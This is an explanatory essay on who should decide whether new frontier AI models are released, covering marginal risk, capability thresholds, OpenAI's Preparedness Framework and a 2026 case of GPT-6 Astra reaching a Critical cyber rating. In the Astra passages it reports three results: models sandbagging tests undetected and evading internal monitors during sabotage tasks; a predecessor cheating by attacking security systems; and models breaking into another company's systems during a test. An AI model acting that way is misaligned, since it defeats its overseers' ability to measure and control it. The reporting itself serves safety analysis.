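# Deciding whether a new frontier AI model does more good than harm, and who should decide

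## What has to be decided when a new model is ready

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system that is among the most capable at the time. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and every few months one of them finishes a model more capable than its last. Someone has to judge whether the new model would add more good than harm, and someone needs the authority to act on that judgement. Developers release most of these models, but not all. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, over safety concerns.

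### The points at which someone can say no

A model consists of *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model. Over a model's life, its developer makes several decisions about who may run it, and some are easier to reverse than others.

| Decision | What a yes allows | What the developer can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Spending money and computing power on a new model | It can stop the run, at the cost of what it has spent |
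| Internal deployment | Use inside the company, including to build later models | It can switch the model off, but the work the model has done remains |
| Limited release | Access for selected users, or with some capabilities switched off | It can cut off access |
| General release | Access for anyone, through the developer's servers | It can tighten safeguards or cut off access |
| Publication of weights | Anyone can download, run and alter the model | Nothing |
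| Withdrawal | The end of access to a model already in use | It can restore access |

Developers must decide whether to train a model before anyone can test it, so they have to rely on forecasts from earlier models. Some have still committed to conditions at this stage. OpenAI (2024) told a US government agency that it would not train a model in its "Critical" risk category unless safeguards could bring the risk down to "Medium". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a Meta policy with a tier at which the company stops development. The trigger in such policies is usually a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability that the developer names in advance.

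*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that developers often deploy their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know far less about how they make this decision than about public releases. A limited release, which Anthropic chose for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, reaches more users than internal deployment. It can also give defenders time to strengthen their systems before attackers have the same model. OpenAI suggested in its 2024 submission that operators of critical infrastructure get early access for this reason.

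While a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can watch how people use it and shut out those who abuse it. OpenAI, for example, says it worked with Microsoft to detect and cut off state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines without any contact with OpenAI.

Once a model's weights are public, people can copy them, store them in many countries and modify them, and no developer can find and delete every copy. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes such models as having "no undo button", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of published weights as an international problem for the same reason. Filters and account bans operate on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to downloaded copies, and someone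 with the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing harmful requests. The risk can therefore grow after publication, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues using the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as its example.

A developer can also lose control of a model's weights without deciding to release them. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to release the weights later. The weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Protection against theft matters for limited and general release as well, because a thief could publish the weights in either case.

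Developers have particular reason to be cautious about publishing weights, because they can delay publication but cannot undo it. Waiting also delays the real benefits of open weights that OpenAI itself lists, such as academic research on the insides of models and the freedom to run a model on one's own device. Withdrawing a model from service similarly harms customers who have built their work around it.

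### The terms, with a lock pick as the example

To illustrate the terms, suppose a firm that sells an electric lock pick to locksmiths has finished a better one. The new pick is the *successor*, and the old one, which it would replace, is the *predecessor*. The successor opens more kinds of lock in less time, so people locked out of their homes wait less, but it would also help burglars.

How bad the second fact is depends on the *baseline*, the situation the firm compares the new pick with. Suppose that burglars always use the best pick they can get, and take some invented numbers for one town. Burglars break into 90 homes a year if nobody sells electric picks, 100 if the predecessor is the best pick on sale, 108 if a rival firm's stronger pick is on sale, and 112 if the successor is on sale to anyone. The *marginal risk* of the successor is the harm it adds beyond what people could already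 do or would suffer anyway. The same pick therefore adds 4 burglaries a year compared with the rival's pick, 12 compared with the predecessor, and 22 compared with having no electric picks.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) calls the total, here 112, the absolute risk. It lists the baselines used for AI: human performance, the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. Developers often don't say which baseline they use. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews their published policies and finds them inconsistent about whether the baseline already includes modern AI. A marginal risk should also be given as a number of deaths or burglaries, not as a percentage. As *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far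 worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

A related term, *uplift*, is how much a new tool improves one person's success at one task. If a novice burglar gets through two doors in ten with a crowbar and seven in ten with the new pick, the uplift is five doors in ten.

The *incremental benefit* is the good that the successor adds beyond what the baseline already provides. Suppose the new pick saves a locked-out householder twenty minutes compared with its predecessor, but only three compared with the rival's pick. Using the rival's pick as the baseline makes the marginal risk look small, but it makes the benefit look small too. A firm that measures the harm against its rival's pick and the benefit against a town with no picks will overstate the new pick's net benefit.

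*Safeguards* are measures that lower the risk. The firm might sell only to licensed locksmiths and stamp a serial number on every pick. Some picks would still reach burglars, for instance from stolen vans. The risk that remains with safeguards in place is the *residual risk*. If safeguards cut the number of burglaries the town could expect from 112 to 109, with the rival's pick already on sale, the marginal risk over the rival's pick would fall from 4 to 1. For an AI model, safeguards include training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts and securing the weights against theft. None of these is fully reliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attacks designed to get round safeguards succeed less often than they used to, but still at a relatively high rate.

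Last, a *decision right* is recognised authority to approve, delay, block or withdraw a product. The head of the lock-pick firm has one, and so would a town council that licensed such tools. A residents' association that the firm invites to comment has only a right to be consulted, because the firm can hear its comments and still sell the pick.

### How to compare, and who decides

Deciding whether a new model's benefits outweigh its new harms raises two questions. The first is how to compare the world with the model to the world without it, and the second is whose judgement counts. Two members of the town council might agree that the new lock pick adds one burglary a year and that this is acceptable, but still disagree about whether the firm should have been free to reach that conclusion alone.

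Governments and companies can both use fixed limits, comparisons with existing systems, or an open weighing of benefits and risks. In US aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, a government agency, sets a fixed limit on how often catastrophic failures may occur, and aircraft makers work to it. AI developers that adopt capability thresholds also set limits in advance, but they choose the limits themselves. European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the current state of the art. Williams and colleagues found at least six AI companies whose policies refer, explicitly or implicitly, to comparison with competitors' models, a standard the companies chose themselves. Meta says it considers benefits as well as risks in some of its release decisions, and a public regulator could do the same.

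Who decides matters more when the decision requires weighing benefits against harms than when it only requires applying a numerical limit. An outsider can check whether a developer has respected a limit, but it is much harder to check whether a developer has correctly weighed a cure for a disease against a rise in fraud, so whoever does the weighing has more discretion.

### Who gains and who bears the harm

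The developer gains revenue, reputation and, from internal use, faster research. Customers benefit from using the model but also bear some of the harm, for example when it gives them bad medical advice, though they at least chose to use it. Third parties neither built nor bought the model, but it can still harm them, as when someone receives a fraudulent email it wrote or a criminal uses it to break into a hospital's network. Third parties can also benefit, as patients do when a model helps to find a drug, and they lose those benefits if the model isn't released.

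Listing everyone affected is hard even for a product with one purpose. Ziosi and colleagues cite an engineering standard that lists the people affected by self-driving cars, from drivers and pedestrians to taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates. The list for a general-purpose model has no natural boundary.

This split matters because the total can be favourable while some people end up worse off. The household that suffers the extra burglary gets none of the lock-pick firm's profits. Economists call harm that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. If whoever decides collects much of the gain and bears little of the harm, they have a reason to approve too readily. Officials can also have a reason to be too cautious, if they are blamed for every accident and get no credit for useful products.

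The balance of benefits and harms also depends on the decision. When a developer uses a model only internally, it gets the immediate benefit, but an accident could still hurt people outside the company. When a developer publishes the weights, researchers and small firms that could never have trained the model also benefit, and the harms can reach people in countries whose governments had no part in the choice.

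### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI was among the first developers to face these questions in public. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (weights), trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company would publish only a much smaller version and withhold the full model's weights, training data and training code, because it feared people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It also acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work, so it hoped mainly to gain time. MIT Technology Review reported that some AI researchers thought the decision was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity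 stunt.

In May 2019 OpenAI adopted what it called staged release for GPT-2, publishing larger and larger versions with time between them to study the effects. The first version had 124 million parameters. OpenAI published a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November, nine months after the announcement. Meanwhile it shared the larger versions with outside partners, who studied, among other things, how convincing readers found the text and how terrorists might use the models. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

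The partners' results were mixed. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremist groups could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company judged too low for the detector to be used alone. When researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, the full model scored 6.91, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter version 6.07. OpenAI said that the small increase over the 774-million version made it more inclined to publish the full model. The size of the increase depended on which earlier version was used as the baseline, since it was 0.19 over the 774-million version but 0.84 over the 355-million version from May.

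OpenAI also reported no strong evidence of misuse. This gives only limited support for the final release, because the most capable version had not been public while the company was looking, and OpenAI conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. The episode also can't show that the delay prevented anything, because nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February. The staged release did produce measurements that no one had at the start. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, says the purpose of the stages was to allow time for this kind of analysis.

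OpenAI took advice but made the decision itself. It released its next model, GPT-3, in 2020 through a paid online service, partly because the income would help pay for its research and because it could respond to misuse more easily than if it had published the weights. In 2021, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access to a model, partly because auditors who depend on the developer for access may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results.

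### Three views on comparison, four on authority

There are three ways to judge whether a new model's risk is acceptable. One is to require that the risk stay under a fixed limit, whatever the model's benefits and whatever else is on the market. Another is to measure how much risk the model adds to what already exists, so that a model no more dangerous than its rivals may pass. The third is to weigh benefits against harms, so that a large enough benefit can justify some added risk. Combinations are common. Meta, for example, sets a fixed limit at its critical threshold and takes benefits into account for models below it.

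Some people think the developer should decide whether to release a model, because it knows the model best. Others would also give a say to independent reviewers, either a *review board* outside the line of management or *embedded evaluators*, who are outside assessors working inside the company with nearly as much access as employees. Others want a government to have the power to block a release. A fourth group would rely on users, the courts and the public, since people can refuse to buy a model, sue for damages or protest once it is out.

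Much of the disagreement among these views depends on two factual questions: how well anyone can measure a model's harms and benefits before release, and whether developers hold a model back when they would lose money or their lead by doing so.

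## The view that risk must stay under a fixed limit

Supporters of a fixed limit on risk hold that no amount of benefit can justify exceeding it. They usually apply the limit to catastrophes, such as an engineered epidemic or an attack that shuts down a country's power grid. They leave lesser harms, such as bad tax advice, to other rules.

Catastrophic risks get a fixed limit partly because nobody can put a catastrophe right. A firm can't compensate people who have died, as it could a burgled household. Developers can also learn from a model's small mistakes and correct them, but a single mistake with a pandemic pathogen could kill millions before anyone learns from it. The victims of a catastrophe would mostly be people who never agreed to the risk, and safety regulators already treat that as a reason for stricter limits. Britain's Health and Safety Executive puts the highest tolerable risk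 of death at about 1 in 1,000 a year for workers, who earn a wage and can leave, but at 1 in 10,000 for members of the public.

Supporters also distrust forecasts of benefit. A developer can nearly always say that its next model will help cure diseases, and nobody can disprove this on the day of release. Suppose a reviewer weighs benefits against harms and values each life at $10 million, which is close to the figures US regulators use. A 1% chance of ten million deaths then counts as a loss of $1 trillion, so a developer that promises $1.1 trillion of economic growth passes the test, whereas under a fixed limit on risk the promised growth would not count.

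### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A *risk threshold* sets the highest acceptable probability for a harm of a given severity. A *capability threshold* is defined by something a model can do, such as helping a novice make a known chemical weapon. A model that reaches a capability threshold may pose more risk, but how much risk it poses also depends on who would misuse it and what would stop them.

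Suppose that 20 criminal groups a year would use a new model to attempt an attack that would kill 1,000 people, each with a 1% chance of success. That makes 0.2 successful attacks a year, or 200 expected deaths. If safeguards stop 95% of the groups, expected deaths fall to 10 a year. The model would still exceed a risk threshold of 5 expected deaths a year, but it would meet a threshold of 20. The safeguards don't change the model's capability, so a capability threshold can show that the model needs safeguards but not whether they are good enough.

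Multiplying probability by severity treats a 1-in-1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths as equal to ten certain deaths. Anyone who thinks a catastrophe is worse than the sum of its deaths, because it also destroys institutions, will want a separate and stricter limit for the largest harms. A limit on each release also doesn't limit the total risk. If five developers each release four models a year, and every release carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe from one year's releases is about 1 in 500.

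In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung call risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. Testers can find out whether a model writes working attack code, but they have little data on how many people would use such code and how much damage they would do. The three authors therefore recommend that companies first decide how much risk is too much, use that limit to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions. They think regulators are ultimately the right people to set the risk limit.

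### High and Critical in OpenAI's framework

The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is built on capability thresholds. It covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm and sets two threshold levels for each.

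| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with laboratory equipment attached, makes a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates the discovery and use of valuable security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
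| AI self-improvement | Helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that it took in 2024, for several months running |

To find out whether a model has reached a level, OpenAI starts with automated tests. For each test, it chooses in advance a score that would indicate the model may have reached that level. It tests a version that hardly ever refuses, at the strongest settings and with the best available supporting software, because a determined attacker would look for the same things. It treats the results as a lower bound, since users may later find ways to get the model to do more. If the tests leave doubt, it can commission slower work such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. OpenAI then makes an overall judgement that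 considers both the results and how good the tests were, rather than applying a score cutoff automatically.

A model at High needs strong security controls while OpenAI develops it. Before release, it also needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model at Critical needs sufficient safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI also commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a non-profit that tests AI models, found such stopping conditions in the policies of eight out of twelve companies.

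To test whether safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI first lists the ways severe harm could occur, including misuse by people and harmful action by the model itself. For each one, it chooses safeguards, a way of measuring how well they work and a minimum level of effectiveness. It then assesses the risk that remains. An internal committee can recommend release, ask for more evidence or call for stronger safeguards, and the company's leadership decides.

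OpenAI doesn't put a number on the residual risk it will accept. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that the safeguards sections don't specify a level of assurance and so don't commit the company to much. In the example of the criminal groups, two reviewers could agree that safeguards had cut expected deaths from 200 to 10 but disagree about whether that was sufficient, and the framework's wording wouldn't settle the disagreement.

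OpenAI added to its Preparedness Framework in 2026 but left the thresholds in place. In May it published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said the older framework was still the foundation of its approach. In August, after two events described below, OpenAI promised to revise the Preparedness Framework.

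### Google DeepMind's framework and the EU's criteria

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also relies on capability thresholds, which the company calls Critical Capability Levels. A model that reaches one could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took measures against it. In version 3.1, released in April 2026, the company added Tracked Capability Levels below some of these thresholds. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that a model can now need assessment and some safeguards once a risk becomes significant, before it reaches a Critical level. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) places the new levels below the Critical levels for misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

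The same revision raised the standard of protection against theft for models that people could misuse. The new standard starts from the second of five security levels devised by the research organisation RAND and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Google DeepMind (2025) also says that it explicitly determines whether a risk is acceptable as part of its assessments. This is closer to a risk threshold than a finding about capability is, although the company still makes the judgement itself.

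The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets rules for how developers choose their limits. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For each major risk, a signatory must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model hasn't reached, or justify using some other criterion. The tiers may also include estimates of risk. The signatory must allow a safety margin for uncertainty and judge the risks both individually and together. It may go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

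The Code therefore requires developers to explain their risk limits but doesn't set those limits, so a developer with a high tolerance for risk could still comply if it justified its criteria. Developers have less freedom over which risks to assess. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, saying the danger didn't meet its definition of severe harm. But the Code requires every signatory to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, and OpenAI's May 2026 document has tiers for manipulation.

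### Reducing risk below the ceiling

A fixed limit alone gives a developer no reason to make a model safer once its risk is under the limit. British safety law deals with this by requiring employers to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable". An employer must keep reducing a risk until the money, time or trouble the next measure would take is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The rule, which goes back to a 1949 court case about a coal miner's death, lets employers cite that burden as a reason to stop only once the risk is below the limit.

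Suppose a model is expected to cause two deaths a year, which is under its limit, and an extra filter would prevent one of them. If preventing a death is valued at $10 million, a filter that costs $5 million a year is clearly worth installing. The developer should also install one that costs $15 million, because the cost exceeds the benefit, but not grossly. It could refuse one that costs $500 million. The Health and Safety Executive regards a risk of death below about 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable, and doesn't usually press for further measures below that level.

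Safeguards on an AI model can use a lot of computing power and prevent some useful work. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its new system for monitoring models in training and testing used computing power equal to roughly 20% of the amount it was monitoring. A filter that blocks attackers also blocks some people who are trying to fix the same flaws. A developer following the British rule would have to weigh these drawbacks against the harm prevented. To reject a safeguard, it would have to show that the drawbacks were grossly disproportionate. OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimize" doesn't make clear whether the company must keep reducing a risk that is already tolerable.

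### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

In 2026 OpenAI had to apply its highest level for the first time. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities (2026)* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had Critical capabilities in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI had already begun to tighten security after other OpenAI models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test a few weeks earlier.

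On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Working with experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the host computer, and took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

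The definition of Critical refers to "many" well-protected systems, and these examples cover few, so it is unclear whether they meet it. OpenAI seems to have chosen the cautious interpretation, as anyone who takes a fixed limit seriously should.

Two days later OpenAI released Astra. The framework allows the release of a Critical model if its safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI judged that they were, so the release alone did not breach it. OpenAI at first restricted advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. It trained the model to refuse more reliably, monitored its use of tools for unauthorised actions, and accepted some loss of usefulness. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company warned these safeguards could slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated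 to security.

The evidence that the safeguards worked was substantial but mixed. In tests that involved tricking the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks on which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. If a model can hide what it can do, a test result below a threshold is weaker evidence that the model is safe.

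None of these figures measures residual risk. A refusal rate of 91.5% means the model itself failed to refuse about one request in twelve, but other filters may catch many of those. To work out the probability of severe harm, OpenAI would also need to estimate how many capable attackers would try, how often all the safeguards would fail at once, and how much damage would follow.

It is clearer that the limit held for Astra's release than for its development. OpenAI delayed Astra, strengthened its safeguards and restricted the most dangerous functions, so the Critical level had real effects. During development, however, the framework called for a halt until OpenAI had specified a Critical standard. The framework lists detailed security controls for High but has no comparable list for Critical. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.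 *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities (2026)*, published on 18 August, still described that revision as future work.

By then OpenAI had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold, but it continued some training and testing of Astra under the new controls. OpenAI could reply that the duty to halt began only with the formal rating on 1 September, by which time it had set out what the safeguards had to achieve. Even on that reading, OpenAI had fixed the Critical threshold in advance but was still working out the level of safety required above it when it already had a nearly finished model.

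### How much the published limits commit developers to

The gap in OpenAI's framework is common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they organise responsibility for them. The paper recorded a score, supporting quotations and reasons for each company on each criterion.

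Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted, for each criterion, the best practice that any of the twelve already use. That makes it hard to argue that the criteria demand the impossible. The room for improvement was largest in governance, where the combined best practices scored 75% and the median company 20%. In risk analysis, which includes setting limits, the combined best practices scored only 39%.

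Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any condition that an outsider could measure. Companies also wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, or promised to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them. Most had almost no process for finding dangers that weren't already on their lists, and a company can't keep a risk under a limit if nobody has thought to measure it.

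These scores measure written policies, so a careless company with a precise policy could outscore a careful one with a vague policy. The benchmark came from earlier work by Siméon Campos and others, and Campos also co-wrote the scoring study, so companies could reasonably dispute the choice of criteria. The scores also predate Google DeepMind's 2026 revision. The finding about risk tolerance is less open to dispute, because anyone can check whether a framework states a probability of harm.

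### OpenAI's proposal for limits on intelligence

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed a different kind of limit, shared by all developers. Their *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how much more intelligent AI may become than people. Developers could loosen the limits as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than lose humanity's control over its future. This is the reasoning behind a fixed limit, because it allows no benefit to compensate for that loss.

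They suggested measuring progress partly by *perplexity*, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had explained eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. To score it on a text of N tokens, take the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next, and calculate

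log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p over all N tokens.

A lower log-perplexity means better predictions. Perplexity is e raised to this number, and it can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is effectively choosing between. Pachocki put log-perplexity on OpenAI's main test text at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. He said a recent model, at about 0.76, had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the effective number of choices fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the recent model. He expected further major capabilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but did not know what they would be.

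This ignorance is his main reason for favoring the measure. A test for bioweapons skills can detect only the dangers its designers thought of, while models have tended to get better at prediction before showing abilities that nobody had planned to test. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

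However, perplexity is further removed from harm than an ordinary capability threshold because it doesn't measure any dangerous task. Pachocki acknowledged that developers use different test texts and that nobody knows the lowest possible score. Perplexity also misses improvements made after the initial training on text, including the written reasoning that greatly improved recent models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score could therefore have allowed most of those three years' progress without any new safeguards. OpenAI's leaders proposed using perplexity alongside other evaluations, which would help, but they didn't name the others.

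The proposal also lacks most of what a working limit needs. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that it does not specify where the first threshold lies, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that crossed the threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that the test for passing the first threshold should focus on whether people can monitor what a model does, but they set no pass mark. A pass mark would have mattered for Astra, which OpenAI released even though it was harder to monitor than its predecessor.

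### Whether a ceiling hides a weighing of benefits

Critics argue that a fixed limit only moves the weighing of benefits to an earlier date. The only sure way to avoid all risk from new models is to build none, so anyone who sets a limit above zero has already decided that AI is worth some danger. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as starting at thousands of deaths, so it would not cover an attack that killed 300 people, though the company has other safeguards for lesser harms. It is hard to see how anyone could have chosen thousands over hundreds without considering how many useful models a lower threshold would delay.

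Supporters of a fixed limit can concede this and still want the weighing done early. By the time a model is finished, the developer has spent the money, customers are waiting, and a rival may be about to release something similar. The people deciding know what the company would lose by withholding it. Two years earlier, nobody knows which model the limit will stop or how much that model would have earned, so it's easier to ask how much danger the public should bear. A published limit also lets outsiders notice when a company relaxes it, which is one reason Stelling and colleagues want companies to state their risk tolerance explicitly.

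That reply holds only if the limit is specific and hard to change. A company that can rewrite its own limit can do so when the limit begins to cost it money. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Even a change with a reasonable explanation can make an old promise impossible to check. In 2024, OpenAI undertook to bring Critical risks down to "Medium", but it removed that level the following year because, it said, the level had played no part in its decisions. Where a policy requires only that safeguards be sufficient, most of the weighing still happens at release.

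A fixed limit can also lead to bad decisions about models close to it. It would block a model just above the limit that might save a million lives, and allow a nearly useless one just below it. Supporters can answer that the developer should first try to get under the limit with better safeguards or a limited release. If that fails and the benefit is that large, they would rather change the limit openly for every developer than make an exception for one that wants to sell its model. The delay while people argue about the change could lead to deaths, and supporters of a fixed limit have to accept that.

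## The view that a new model should be compared with what already exists

A fixed limit can stop a release without making anyone much safer. Suppose a new model would give a novice enough help to make a known chemical weapon, but a rival already sells a model that gives the same help. If the developer withholds its model, a would-be attacker will use the rival's. The developer loses sales and users lose whatever the new model does better, while the number of attacks hardly changes.

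Supporters of comparison want developers to count only the harm that a release would add. Doctors reason the same way when they test a drug. They compare patients who took it with similar patients who didn't, so that they don't credit the drug with recoveries that would have happened without it. Likewise, withholding a model doesn't prevent harm that people would have suffered without it. If careful developers hold back models that add almost no risk, their customers may also move to companies with weaker safeguards, which could increase total harm.

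### The six steps of a marginal risk analysis

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea into a method. They wrote it for models with published weights, but most of it works for any release. An analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time and goes through six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
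2. Estimate how much of this misuse already happens without the model.
3. Describe the defences that society already has, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Give evidence of the risk that the model adds, given that existing misuse and those defences.
5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against the added risk, including with new defences that AI makes possible.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

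Kapoor and colleagues tried the method on two kinds of misuse and reached opposite results. The first was making fake sexual images of real people. Photo-editing software had long made this possible, and one automated service on the messaging app Telegram had already produced more than 100,000 such images of women. Kapoor and colleagues still judged the marginal risk of open image models considerable, because users could adapt a model to depict a particular person and then pass it to people with no technical skill. They also judged the defences weak. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so the developer can't block anyone from using them.

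The second case was the automated search for security flaws in software. Attackers and defenders had both used tools for this for decades, and defenders can also examine their own systems more closely than outsiders can. The paper found no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models this way, and judged the marginal risk low.

That second result dates from February 2024 and depends on an assumption, which the paper lists under step six, that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. GPT-6 Astra has since found and exploited previously unreported flaws, so anyone repeating the analysis for a model that strong would have to defend the assumption again.

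Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They concluded that none of the six could show by itself that open models had increased the risk, but not that the studies were wrong. For example, a study might show that a chatbot gives accurate facts about dangerous pathogens but not check whether a search engine gives the same facts. Two studies from 2024 that did compare language models with the internet found no significant increase in people's access to the information needed for a biological attack.

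The method isn't a complete guide to whether to release a model, as its authors acknowledge. It has no step for weighing added risk against added benefit or for counting what people lose when a developer withholds a model, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

### When an existing model doesn't make a new one harmless

The case for comparison assumes that an attacker who can't get one model will do just as well with another. This is plausible for simple misuse, such as writing a fraudulent email, but less so when attackers have to get past safeguards, because a second model gives them another chance to do so.

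Suppose a rival's model blocks 95% of attempts to get help with an attack, so 5% succeed. A developer then releases a model that also blocks 95%. If the two sets of safeguards have unrelated weaknesses, an attacker who tries each model once will succeed with probability 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. The release has nearly doubled the attacker's chance of success, even though the new model is as safe as its rival. Real safeguards share some weaknesses, so the true increase would be smaller, but a developer can't assume it is zero just because the two models have the same test scores.

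Accidents caused by a new model would add to those caused by existing models rather than replace them. If two companies each run a model that might sabotage its developer's systems, the first company's risk doesn't reduce the second's. Kapoor and colleagues defined marginal risk only for deliberate misuse, so developers stretch the definition when they apply it to models acting on their own.

Whether a harm would happen anyway also depends on timing. The developer of the most capable model can't say that an equal one is already on sale, but it may predict that a rival will release one in six months. If the model would enable four serious attacks a year and the prediction is right, withholding it would prevent two attacks, and perhaps more if defenders use the six months well. The prediction can also be self-fulfilling, since a rival may be hurrying because it expects the first developer to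 release.

### Baselines with a fixed date

Developers have chosen very different baselines, and the choice can decide the result. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a type of harm only if it is "net new", meaning that the people in question could not already cause it at that scale and cost with existing tools and without frontier AI. OpenAI gives tools available in 2021 as an example of existing tools.

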